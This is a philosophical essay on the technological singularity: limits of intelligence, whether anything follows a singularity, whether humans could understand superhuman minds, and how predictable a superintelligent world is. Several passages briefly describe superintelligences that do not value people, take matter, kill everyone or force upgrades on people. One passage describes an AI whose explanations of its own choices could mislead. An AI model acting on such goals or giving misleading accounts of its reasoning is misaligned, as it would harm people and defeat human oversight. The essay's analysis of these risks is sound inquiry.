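Some critics doubt that intelligence has a single scale. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections to a singularity included the difficulty of measuring intelligence, a possible physical limit and computational complexity. Szabo went further and questioned whether general intelligence exists. He pointed out that mental arithmetic was a main sign of intelligence around 1900, and that machines now do it incomparably faster, which hasn't much troubled anyone. He argued that particular operations such as arithmetic and typesetting have grown exponentially, but intelligence in general has not. He expected specialised machines to beat any general one in the market.

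That forecast has held up poorly, since Anthropic's Claude models now prove theorems and help to build their successors. But if there were no general scale of intelligence, the question of an upper limit would have to be asked separately for each ability. People easily reach the maximum skill at noughts and crosses, while machines may never reach the maximum at chess. Chalmers avoids defining intelligence for this reason, according to Hutter, and argues only that many capacities connected with it might explode. A machine that surpassed people in all these capacities would be more intelligent than they are on any reasonable scale.

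Others think that new kinds of problems will always leave room for more intelligence. The time hierarchy theorem supports this view, because for any time limit there are solvable problems that take longer. Hutter adds that it is easy to invent a game that would defeat a computer made from all the matter within reach.

The Legg-Hutter measure already includes all such games that a computer could simulate, and it still has a maximum. The disagreement is about how much each new kind of problem should count. Suppose agents learn to solve one kind after another. If every kind counts for one point, an agent that can solve m kinds scores m, and the scale has no upper limit. If the first kind counts for 1/2 and each later kind for half as much as the one before, the same agent scores 1 − 1/2^m, which never reaches 1. Both scales rank the agents in the same order, so asking which agent is more intelligent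 will not show which scale is right.

### What "unbounded" can still mean

Under known physics, a machine of fixed size cannot improve forever. A kilogram of matter in a litre of space can hold at most about 2 × 10^31 bits, and therefore only finitely many different programs. On any fixed scale of intelligence, at least one of these programs scores highest. Endless improvement would require ever more matter or space, and the accelerating expansion of the universe probably limits those too.

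Intelligence could have an upper limit that no agent ever reaches. For every computable agent there may be a slightly better one, just as every number below 1 has another between it and 1. The gains could become too small for anyone to notice.

For people, the most important sense of "no upper limit" is that any limit lies so far above them that it makes no difference to them. Hutter considers the opposite possibility, that people are already close to the best any agent can do, and that machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent but still comprehensible. He can't rule this out, but he doubts it. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs than worms, and he sees no good reason why the series should end with humans.

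Ord warns that self-improving machines might also stop well short of the limit. Two intelligence explosions that began with different designs or amounts of hardware could end at different levels.

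## Is there a period after a singularity at all?

Read literally, the no-other-side claim means that no period follows a technological singularity. Hardly anyone has defended it in that form. Yudkowsky came closest in the 1998 debate, when he answered the question of what life will be like after the singularity with only "Mu", a word from a Zen story used to reject a question that assumes something false.

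### The case for "Mu"

People usually imagine the future by changing a few things about the present. In a longer essay from the same year, Yudkowsky argued that this would fail because a superintelligence could rebuild everything from scratch instead of altering what it found, and only things it had a reason to rebuild would remain. He therefore proposed that anyone who makes a prediction about life after the singularity must be able to justify it to an AI that starts with no assumptions.

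Suppose someone predicts that people will still compete for status. Yudkowsky thought that such predictions ultimately rest on three foundations, and he expected all of them to go:

- Evolution shaped human desires, but a superintelligence could design better than evolution does.
- Everyday physics is wasteful. A basketball in flight uses septillions of tiny components to trace a curve that a computer can get from a simple integral. He expected a superintelligence to turn the matter into computers and simulate the ball.
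- Game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose, lies behind the social emotions. It needs separate agents with conflicting goals and limited resources, and there might no longer be any.

If he was right, the question "What will life be like?" may have no answer, because it assumes that something like human society will still exist. But there would still be a period after the singularity. In the same way, the year 80 still happened, even though it is a bad question to ask what Pompeii exported that year, since a volcano had buried the town in 79.

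Yudkowsky allowed for a later period. He wrote that people might reach "the Other Side of Dawn", though human civilization would not. In the longer essay he considered what might happen to them there, depending on whether superintelligences needed more matter, whether they valued people, and whether they would upgrade people by force. If they needed the matter and did not value people, everyone would die. If they valued people but did not force upgrades on them, people could live in simulated worlds until they were ready for something more.

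He also listed the possibility that the world is a computer simulation, and that whoever runs it might not permit a singularity and might switch the simulation off. He rated this "slightly plausible". This world would then have no later moment, but only because it had been shut down, and time would presumably continue outside the simulation.

In 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky believed that moral questions have true answers, that a superintelligence would probably find them, and that it was "totally improbable" for one to keep arbitrary goals that people had given it. He later came to think that a superintelligence could pursue almost any goal, so what follows depends on the goals its makers give it, on purpose or by accident. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title is a definite forecast about a period for which he had offered only "educated guesses"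 in 1998.

### Infinitely many steps before a fixed date

A more mathematical argument for the claim starts from t*, the date at which capability becomes infinite in some models of self-improvement. In the earlier example with a t* of four years, capability after t years is

A = (1 − t/4)^−2

At four years the formula divides by zero. At five years it gives 16, the same value as at three years, but this number is meaningless because the formula makes capability fall after t*, while the growth equation behind it only allows capability to rise. The model therefore doesn't determine the state of the world at t* or any later date.

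It is tempting to conclude that there can be no such state. The philosopher James Thomson made a similar move in 1954 with an imaginary reading lamp. Pressing a button turns the lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. The lamp starts off. Somebody presses the button once in the first minute, again in the next half minute, again in the next quarter, and so on, so that infinitely many presses take two minutes. Thomson asked whether the lamp is then on or off:

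1. It can't be on, because nobody ever turned it on without at once turning it off.
2. It can't be off, because somebody turned it on at the start, and afterwards nobody turned it off without at once turning it on.
3. It must be one or the other, which is a contradiction.

Thomson concluded that nobody could complete infinitely many tasks, even in principle. *Tasks, Super-Tasks, and the Modern Eleatics* (Benacerraf, 1962) argues that his reasoning fails because its first two steps apply only to moments before the two minutes are up. Benacerraf imagines that Aladdin and Bernard both follow the instructions perfectly, but at two minutes Aladdin's lamp is on and Bernard's is off. Neither outcome contradicts anything that happened earlier, since the instructions do not cover that moment.

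He gives a parallel with numbers, calling 1/2 foul, 1/4 fair, 1/8 foul, 1/16 fair, and so on. The sequence approaches zero, but nobody has said whether zero is fair or foul, and that is no reason to doubt that zero exists.

The difficulty arises because there is no last press. *Two concepts of completing an infinite number of tasks* shows this by counting the presses with the infinite whole numbers of a non-standard arithmetic. Each of these numbers is even or odd, and a series of that length has a last member, so the lamp ends as it started if the number of presses is even and in the opposite state if it is odd. On the usual way of counting, there is no last press, just as there would be no last generation of machines before t* to settle what exists at t*. According to an entry on such tasks in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the world must still be in some specific state at t*,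 though we have serious trouble specifying it.

The lamp could end up in either of its two states, but no finite level of capability would join smoothly onto a curve that has risen past every finite level. Capability need not continue smoothly, however, since the machines might have melted at t*, in which case their capability would be zero.

Benacerraf describes a genie who shrinks as he runs along a racecourse, so that he is half his height at the halfway point and an eighth of it with an eighth of the course left. He passes every point before the finishing line but vanishes without reaching it, which is logically possible. A defender of the no-other-side claim could say that the self-improving machines disappear in the same way. But the rest of the world can continue after the genie vanishes, and that moment can be "earth's first moment without him", in Benacerraf's words. Someone who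 claims that the rest of the world ends at t* needs a reason other than infinite improvement.

Benacerraf did not claim to have shown that anyone could complete infinitely many tasks. The parts of a real lamp would soon wear out, and he thought Aladdin and Bernard would too. Physical limits also rule out the machines' version, so the argument from t* fails for two reasons.

### A future that never reaches the date

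Benacerraf's answer relies on a clock outside the process, and the best literal argument for "no after" removes that clock. Hutter contrasts *insiders*, software minds living in a simulated world, with *outsiders*, biological people watching from the ordinary world. If the insiders and their simulated surroundings speed up together, the insiders notice no change in themselves and see only the outside world slowing down.

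Suppose the simulation follows the timetable of the speed explosion, doubling in speed after every two years of the insiders' time and reaching infinite speed after four calendar years. When the insiders have lived for twenty years, about 34 hours remain before the four-year date. When they have lived for fifty, less than four seconds remain. Yet they still have an endless future ahead of them, because the outside universe seems to slow towards a stop and the four-year date never arrives for them.

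In the insiders' own time, nothing comes after the singularity, but only because their history never stops. That makes them an odd fit for the claim that a singularity has no other side. Tipler's collapsing universe would have the same effect on the minds inside it, but there the universe ends for everyone, whereas Hutter's outsiders live on past the singularity. If the computers have a top speed, the insiders live through a finite amount of time before the four-year date and pass it like everybody else.

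### Improvement that never stops, and improvement that does

If improvement continues forever but never becomes infinite, as with exponential growth, whether there is a period after the singularity depends on what "after the singularity" means. No period would come after the end of improvement, but all later improvement would come after the appearance of the first superintelligence. Each moment of progress would be followed by another, just as each whole number is followed by a larger one.

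The period after a singularity might keep changing so much that a description accurate ten years after the first superintelligence would be useless ten years later. The period since the invention of writing has also changed greatly, from Babylon to the internet, and historians can still discuss it as a whole.

Physical limits make a plateau more likely than endless improvement. Hutter notes that an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter becomes ever better computers, stops when that matter is the best possible computer. An outward explosion stops when all the matter within reach is in use.

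Bostrom calls the endpoint of technological development *technological maturity*, a condition in which a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. The definition doesn't specify how the civilization uses these capabilities, so a mature civilization could be a tyranny, a paradise or a set of warring states, and it could change from one to another. Hutter expects that even a simulated society with a fixed supply of computing power would keep producing inventions, fashions and art.

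A plateau would also last far longer than the singularity before it. The Sun will keep shining for about five billion years, so if reaching technological maturity took a thousand years, the plateau could last five million times as long without anyone leaving the solar system.

### A horizon that recedes

Other writers hold that nobody will ever get to the other side of the singularity because nobody will ever arrive at it. In the 1998 debate, Alexander Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon depends on an observer, can be approached from many places, and has an "ever-elusive position". He no longer believed in a single point at which development would break. He thought civilization was already beyond most people's understanding, and that the future would look about equally confusing to them.

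Michael Lorrey developed the idea on the Extropians list that September. He argued that people become more intelligent as they approach a singularity, so they can see further ahead. They always regard themselves as ordinary humans, those behind them as primitive, and whatever lies furthest ahead as superhuman. Lorrey concluded that the singularity is always in the future and will never be reached. Another member, den Otter, replied that if "singularity" means the emergence of superintelligence, it is a real event with a fixed date.

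Both can be right because they are talking about different things. A walker never reaches the horizon but does reach places that were beyond it that morning. If Lorrey's horizon moves ahead of its observers, they must be moving too, into years they once could not foresee.

Kevin Kelly added a mathematical argument in 2006, in *The Singularity Is Always Near*. If a capability doubles every two years, its curve on a chart with a linear scale that ends today rises almost vertically at the right-hand edge, as if a singularity were imminent. Ten years later, the capability is 32 times as high. On a chart redrawn to fit, today's peak reaches only a thirty-second of the way up, and the almost vertical part has moved to the new edge. Kelly calls the singularity a "traveling mirage" and thinks Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800. He still held this view when he reposted the essay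 twenty years later.

The argument is sound for exponential growth, but as a commenter on Hacker News objected, models of a singularity usually assume faster growth. In a hyperbolic model, growth reaches infinity at a fixed date. In the example with a four-year t*, an observer has three years left after one year and two years left after two. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, instead said that his metaphor referred to an event horizon, not a point of infinity.

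Kelly also argues that people can recognize a great transition only in retrospect, not while they are in it. He imagines a caveman at a campfire who announces that they are all talking, but his companions have no idea what he means. Since people can look back on a transition only from a later time, this part of Kelly's case presupposes a period after it.

### Crossing without noticing

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the boldest claim of this kind in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025): "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." People argued fiercely about this on social media, according to Fortune (2025). By January 2026, Elon Musk had also said that we have entered the singularity, according to prinz's *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff* (2026).

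Altman describes a singularity that "happens bit by bit", with no visible break. He says exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. People are amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph, then soon wonder when it will write a beautiful novel. He expects that in the 2030s people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, though those years will probably be unlike any before in other important ways. He also forecast that 2026 would likely bring systems capable of novel insights, and that year's AI-generated proofs support the forecast. So whatever he means by an event horizon, he could still make a correct prediction about eighteen months past it.

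Altman's event horizon metaphor is less gentle than his title, because someone who falls into a very large black hole may notice nothing at the horizon but can no longer turn back. A calm crossing is also weak evidence of a calm future, since in the first year of the growth models described earlier, the curve that goes to infinity is hard to distinguish from those that don't. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Mowshowitz praised Altman for sharing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when "very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine".

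Whether passing through a singularity feels smooth probably depends on whether the observer keeps up. Lorrey's receding horizon assumes that observers do, but Hutter's outsiders do not. At first they can record the insiders' affairs and study them in slow motion, falling further and further behind. Later their instruments are too slow to measure anything but coarse physical properties such as heat. An inward explosion then looks to them like a black hole seen from a safe distance. In an outward explosion there is no safe distance, because the insiders compete with the outsiders for matter, and the outsiders can only flee until the expansion overtakes them.

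Hutter suspects that nobody would witness a singularity of intelligence, because insiders may feel no change and outsiders lose track of it too early. He asks whether an explosion that neither group experiences has happened at all. This doesn't affect the narrower question of whether a period follows, since time continues after an event even if nobody observes it.

### Whose period ends?

On the reading closest to the early texts, only the human period ends. Vinge forecast in 1993 that "the human era will be ended", and Ulam wrote that human affairs "as we know them" could not continue, but neither wrote that nothing would follow.

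Vinge attached to his 1998 reply a sketch of what might follow a singularity, which he had written two years earlier for a science-fiction convention. The sketch uses bacteria and corporations as models. Bacteria of very different types exchange genes, so a strain that loses a contest can still contribute to later solutions. Similarly, a failed company's knowledge can survive elsewhere. Vinge imagined a network of billions of minds that compete in this way. They would merge into something enormous to work on a hard problem, then split into smaller souls, "perhaps of merely human size". He found this world frightening because no self in it would last, but he did not think it had to be cruel.

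The human era might even continue in some form. Vinge mentions a scenario by Hans Moravec in which old-style humans keep the Earth while competition is harsh everywhere else. In 1998 Yudkowsky gave a moderate probability to "leakage", in which superintelligences find a way out of this universe and leave people more or less where they were. Benford expected that most of humanity would barely notice if a few minds moved beyond its view.

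So a defender of the no-other-side claim has to rely on the word "meaningful" and say for whom. Altman observes that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and are only playing games. He hopes that the jobs of a thousand years from now will look very fake to us, and has no doubt that they will feel important to the people doing them. A period can thus seem pointless from outside and still matter a great deal to the people living in it. The reverse is also possible, since we could easily envy a period that its inhabitants might find empty. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what purpose people could still find at technological maturity, when machines can do everything that needs doing.

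If people die out, the answer depends on what replaces them. Vinge's merging minds might care about their problems as much as any human scientist does. Yudkowsky considered a superintelligence that becomes certain no goal has any value and stops acting. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a worse case, a society full of advanced technology in which nobody is conscious. He compares it to a Disneyland without children. Such a society could last for billions of years without mattering to anyone in it.

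## Could human beings understand minds far more intelligent than their own?

People who live to see the period after a technological singularity may still fail to understand the machines that shape it. Vinge expected this, and for years he explained why by comparing Mark Twain with a goldfish. He thought that Twain, if brought into the twenty-first century, would come up to speed in a day or two. Twain would lack only information, which a teacher could supply, but a goldfish lacks the ability to learn from a teacher. Vinge thought that people would be in the goldfish's position with respect to superhuman minds.

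### The goldfish argument

As an argument with premises, the analogy looks like this:

1. A goldfish cannot understand the human world, and no explanation would change that.
2. It fails because people are so much more intelligent than goldfish.
3. Superhuman minds would be about as far above people as people are above goldfish.
4. People therefore could not understand superhuman minds, however patiently somebody explained them.

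Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, though Hal Finney pointed out that even insects predict people well enough to avoid them. The third is a guess about machines that nobody has built. The 1998 debate was mostly about the second, which makes understanding depend on how far apart two minds are on a single scale. If a goldfish fails to understand people for some other reason, that reason may not apply to people trying to understand more intelligent minds.

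### Minds that can abstract

In his comment on Vinge, Robin Hanson suggested that one mind's ability to understand the general nature of another depends mainly on whether it can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds. Goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, so they would not understand people even if people were much less clever. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results, and far more restricted ones. Our ancestors' minds became general in this sense when they acquired language. A superhuman mind would also be general, so Twain is a better comparison for us than the goldfish.

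Hanson (1998) complained in *Incomprehensible Minds* that Vinge's picture implies a terrible failure of the sciences of mind. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers have many concepts for describing the minds of people, animals and machines. They can use these concepts to imagine many possible minds and ask which ones somebody would want to build. Anyone who calls superintelligence incomprehensible is predicting that these concepts will miss everything important about it. So far, the concepts have worked for machines that outperform people at particular tasks. The engineers who built Deep Blue could not have beaten it at chess, but they knew how it chose its moves.

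Hanson's line may be less sharp than his argument requires. Chimpanzees can learn to use some symbols, so abstraction seems to come in degrees below the human level, and there could be further degrees above it. Language also doesn't ensure that a person can learn whatever another person can teach. Most people never follow a proof in advanced mathematics, and it is hard to say how many of them could if they had the time. Hanson conceded that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him.

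He also argued that although one person can handle only so much complexity, groups already understand things that none of their members do. Damien Sullivan mentioned the Boeing 747, which reportedly no single person fully understands. This argument is weaker than it seems, because even if a thousand engineers each understand one part of a machine, there may be nobody who can explain why the whole machine behaves as it does.

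### What a universal machine can do

Sullivan based his own reply on the theory of computation. In 1936 Turing described a *universal machine*, which can read a description of any other computing machine and carry out its steps. Ordinary computers are universal, apart from their limited memory, and so is a person with a rule book, a pencil and enough paper. If a superintelligence is a computer, a person could in principle work through everything it does.

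Sullivan compared the gap between people and superintelligences to the gap between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, which is a difference in degree. A difference in kind would be more like the one between a wristwatch and a computer, and he had seen no evidence of another such step above people. He imagined a mind born knowing all of human mathematics, to which our most advanced theorems seemed as obvious as counting does to us. Such a mind would start further ahead and explore faster, but he thought a broad-minded person with enough time and desire to learn could probably still follow it. He argued that all undamaged human beings and other thinking creatures "share the same area of comprehensibility", though he added that he might never know if he was wrong.

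This argument depends heavily on the qualifiers "in principle" and "enough time". Hutter's lower figure for the human brain is 10^15 operations per second. A person doing one operation per second by hand would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of that activity. If all 8.3 billion people shared the work perfectly and never slept, it would take about a day and a half. But Lloyd's one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter performs 10^40 operations per second, and the same workforce would need about 4 × 10^22 years to reproduce one second of its activity.

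Even unlimited time would not be enough to understand a superintelligence, because a person can carry out steps without understanding them. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. Searle concluded that computers do not understand anything either. Many critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper might understand Chinese, but they generally agreed that the man does not. Someone who simulated a superintelligence with pencil and paper would likewise be following rules without understanding the mind they produced.

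People usually make sense of a long series of steps by grouping them. Most can hold only about four items in mind at once, but one item can be a group of smaller ones. A chess master sees a castled king as a single item, where a beginner sees five or six pieces. Any computation can be broken down into steps that involve only two bits each, so a person could follow any single step of a superintelligence's reasoning. But there might be no way to group those steps that would let a person understand the whole.

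An example in the spirit of the logician Kurt Gödel shows that people can sometimes understand why a statement is true even when its proof from given axioms is too long to read. Given some standard axioms for mathematics, let S be the statement "S has no proof from these axioms with fewer than 10^100 symbols." If S had such a proof, S would be false, so the axioms would have proved something false. Therefore, if the axioms prove only truths, S is true and has no short proof. It does have a very long one, which goes through every shorter string of symbols and confirms that none of them proves S. Nobody could read that proof, but the short argument above shows why S is true. That argument works by also assuming that the axioms prove only truths, which is not itself one of the axioms.

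A new idea can thus replace a proof that is far too long for people to follow, but such an idea may not always exist. Someone could add the new assumption to the axioms and then construct another statement like S for the larger set. Some truths that a mind with vastly more memory could prove may have no explanation short enough for a person to follow in a lifetime.

### Cognitive closure and universal explainers

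The limits Sullivan describes are all limits of time and memory. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued for a different kind of limit in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that property or theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't. McGinn saw no reason why the human mind, which also evolved, should be able to grasp everything.

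McGinn's example was the link between the brain and conscious experience. People can observe experience only through introspection and the brain only through the senses. He argued that no concept they could form from either source would capture whatever connects the two. He did not think the connection was miraculous, and he allowed that another kind of mind might understand it. If superintelligences used concepts that people cannot form, extra centuries of teaching would not help people understand them, and the comparison with goldfish would be fair after all.

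Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, objected that a monkey can't understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers. People understand the question of how brains produce experience, which suggests that they are not in the monkey's position. McGinn can reply that a creature might grasp a question and still be unable to grasp its answer. There might also be questions that no human can formulate, but nobody can give an example of one, so this possibility is hard to support or refute.

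At the other extreme, the physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are *universal explainers*, able to come to understand anything that anyone can explain. A superintelligence might have more memory and speed, but people can get both from computers. Deutsch thinks that claiming some things would be inexplicable to people even with that help is an appeal to the supernatural. That doesn't follow, because McGinn's hidden link would be natural and closed only to minds like ours.

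Deutsch's view also depends on more than universal computation. He can say that creating explanations is a kind of computation that human brains already perform. But a universal computer, which can run any chess program, may be running a bad one. Similarly, a brain could in principle run the best program for finding explanations, but its own program might never lead there. Deutsch's best evidence is that people with brains much like those of Stone Age hunters have explained things that were no help in hunting, such as starlight, heredity and the chemistry of fire.

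Another difference is that Deutsch is concerned with what people could ever understand, and Vinge with what they could understand as it happened. A contributor to the Extropians list imagined an 8086, an Intel processor from 1978, trying to break codes that a far more advanced chip changed every day. The 8086 would eventually break each code, but only long after it had gone out of use. Similarly, people could be universal explainers and still spend their lives bewildered by machines that their descendants will understand.

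People might also be unable to know what a superhuman mind's experiences feel like. Bostrom observed in 1998 that even if we knew the future would contain as much pleasure as physics allows, we might have no idea what such pleasure would feel like. He accepted that posthumans could be as incomprehensible to us in this respect as we are to goldfish. But we can be ignorant in this way about minds that aren't superior to ours. Biologists understand how bats use echoes to find insects, but they don't know what that feels like.

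### How far Vinge retreated

The 1998 commentators mostly doubted that superhuman minds would be unknowable, while Vinge was used to people doubting that machines could ever match human minds. He took Hanson to be saying that any creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge had no "killer argument" against this, so he claimed only that superhuman minds would be "qualitatively less understandable", though he still leaned intuitively towards the stronger claim.

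Vinge also gave his critics some support. Over the previous five or ten years, he had found a more level-headed view of superhumanity increasingly plausible. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably a small part of what goes on in it, and people rely on the rest without knowing how it works. A superhuman mind might have the same structure on a far larger scale. Vinge borrowed Marvin Minsky's idea of the mind as a society of many simple agents. An agent at the top might make decisions based on what the lower levels send up, and this agent "might not appear to be much deeper than a human". Such a creature would seem much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

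People could presumably talk to a mind far more intelligent than their own and follow the reasons it gave. It is less certain that those would be its real reasons, because people are often wrong about their own. In an experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. If the part of a superhuman mind that explained its choices had little access to how it made them, the mind might understand itself no better than these shoppers did, and its honest explanations could mislead everyone.

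The reply mostly satisfied Hanson. In a message to the list on 7 September, he wrote that Vinge evidently did not mean "unknowable" literally, although Vinge still liked to use the word. Hanson also agreed with Vinge that higher technologies might allow "styles of cognition" radically different from ours. He thought they still disagreed about speed. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be very hard to imagine after a billion years of improvement, but Vinge expected a change of that size within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

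Less than two weeks later, Vinge told the list that the coming change would very likely be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. He thought the "innate flexibility of the human mind" had been enough to cope with earlier changes in technology, but doubted that it would be enough for this one. He allowed that people who had enhanced their minds might cope with it easily.

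In a 2008 interview included in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge said that his claims about unintelligibility might be moot if people become more intelligent along the way. Hans Moravec had made the same point to him in 1982. Moravec agreed with everything Vinge said about superhuman intelligence except the word "singularity", because he intended to "ride that curve" and expected the transition to be quite clear to him.

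In his message to the list, Vinge answered this question in terms of identity. Calling a child an enhanced embryo seems wrong because the change is so large. If a person had to change that much to understand a superintelligence, it is doubtful whether the one who finally understood it would be the same person. Smaller enhancements, such as learning algebra or using a computer, don't turn anyone into someone else, but they may not be enough.

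Vinge never gave up the stronger wording. In an interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he called the world after the singularity "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side". *The Singularity and Schools*, by a blogger known as Socrates (2012), reposted an interview in which Vinge was still speaking of "vast and unknowable change". In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Stewart Brand summed up another of Vinge's talks as saying that "the other side of it is unknowable". But Vinge's only real argument for the strong claim was the analogy with animals.

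### Checking, following and grasping

In 2026 AI systems began to solve famous mathematical problems that had defeated people, so mathematicians can now test how well they understand results from a mind better than theirs at some tasks. "Understanding" a result can mean at least three things. For example, the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. Anyone can *check* this with a calculator. A person can *follow* it by adding the numbers one at a time and seeing that every step is right. They can *grasp* why it is true by pairing 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on, which makes fifty pairs that each add up to 101.

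By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Each map has a *Jacobian determinant*, which measures how much it stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another map of the same kind can undo the first. To confirm a counterexample, one only needs to work out its determinant and find two different points that it sends to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that this one is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Mathematicians can check and follow such a result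 in one sitting, but they can't learn from the calculation why such a map should exist or how anybody could have thought of it.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was the opposite case. The hypothesis states that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. If it is true, the count of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof. Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the release as a four-page note and Lean source code, with no paper. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks each step of a proof written in its own language. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), it spares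 mathematicians much of the repeated hand-checking they have done for thousands of years.

Checking the proof took about a day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein (2026) reports that he ran all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, on his university's computers. He found no errors, and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checking program went through the 1,484,729 definitions and results on which the main theorems depend and also found no errors. A person still has to check that the formal theorems state the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier, but this is feasible because there are only five of them to read.

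Following the steps is much harder. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need sixteen years to read the proof's 17 million lines. But much of this length was unnecessary. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that he had made the proof long on purpose. It was really about 60,000 pages. On 25 November a version with 76,000 lines appeared, which the same reader could finish in under four weeks. The proof had shrunk by a factor of more than two hundred in five days, so its original length doesn't show how far it is beyond human understanding.

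Rubinstein also began a guide for human readers, with Claude and two other AI systems as assistants. The draft of 22 November is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a certain sum over powers of prime numbers and two other estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, but for the upper bound it relies on thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. A reader could therefore follow the last part of the argument but had to trust the computer for the rest.

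People have made the least progress in understanding why the hypothesis is true. Landymore wrote on 28 November that mathematicians were scrambling to understand the proof. It drew so much interest that a talk about it by the number theorist Jack Thorne packed a Cambridge lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Two weeks is too short to conclude that mathematicians will fail, since they often need years to absorb a difficult proof by another human.

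Human beings may find that parts of a far more intelligent mind's reasoning have no simple explanation. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any flat map. Mathematicians understand the plan of their proof, which reduces all possible maps to a long list of cases. Fifty years later they still rely on computers to check the cases, and nobody has found a short argument that avoids the list.

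Neither example supports cognitive closure. Claude learned mathematics largely from what people had written, and Rubinstein's draft includes a census of the published results that the Riemann proof uses. A mind that had developed its own mathematics from scratch would be a much harder test. But people might benefit greatly from such a mind without understanding it. Vinge recalled once suggesting that after a singularity, people might be able to attain any goal they could state and whose success they could measure objectively. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was such a goal, and people attained it before they could explain the proof.

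## What can be predicted about a world run by superintelligence?

People can predict some things they don't understand, so a world run by superintelligence might baffle them and still be partly predictable. In the 1998 debate, Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable" and defined an event as predictable to the extent that we can do better than giving every outcome equal odds. By this definition, an outcome can be uncertain and still be predictable. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence justified giving Clinton a very high probability.

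Forecasters can measure "better" with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where 1 is yes and 0 is no, so lower scores are better. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time. Somebody who always says 90% scores 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it doesn't, and has the lower average score only if such events happen more than 70% of the time.

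By this standard the unknowability claim is extremely strong, because it implies that nobody could do better on any question about the period after a singularity than by giving every possible outcome equal odds. The claim also doesn't specify how to divide the outcomes, and the odds depend on that. Extinction gets 50% if the possible outcomes are that humanity survives or dies out, but only a third if survival is split into survival with and without political power.

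### Predicting the winner

Vinge learned early how hard it is to write about a superior mind. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* quotes him recalling that he once submitted a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

A forecaster may only need to know how things turn out, which can be easier than inventing everything a character does, as a writer must. In Yudkowsky's chess example, nobody could foresee Deep Blue's moves without playing as well as it did, but its programmers knew it would try to win and was very good at winning. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that as we become more confident of a program's strength, we become surer that it will win and less sure of its next move, a state of mind called *Vingean uncertainty*.

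The Elo rating system puts numbers on the result. If the stronger player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Between equal players, E is 0.5, so a forecaster can do no better than a coin. With a gap of 400 points, E is 1/1.1, or 0.91. With a gap of 800 points, it is 1/1.01, or 0.99, and the weaker player can expect about one point from a hundred games.

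A thought experiment on Arbital shows that a forecast of who will win a chess game does not come from forecasts of the moves. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, its opponent assigns a probability to every legal move it might make. If there are 20 moves and the player has no idea which it will choose, each gets 5%. Another program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The player has exactly the same expectations about the next move of either program, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move that the player thought unlikely, the move probably has a strength that the player missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

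A forecaster has to know a player's goal to infer from its skill that it will win. If Deep Blue were trying to lose, its skill would make defeat almost certain. An observer who thinks Deep Blue is equally likely to be trying to win or to lose should give it even odds of winning, however high its rating.

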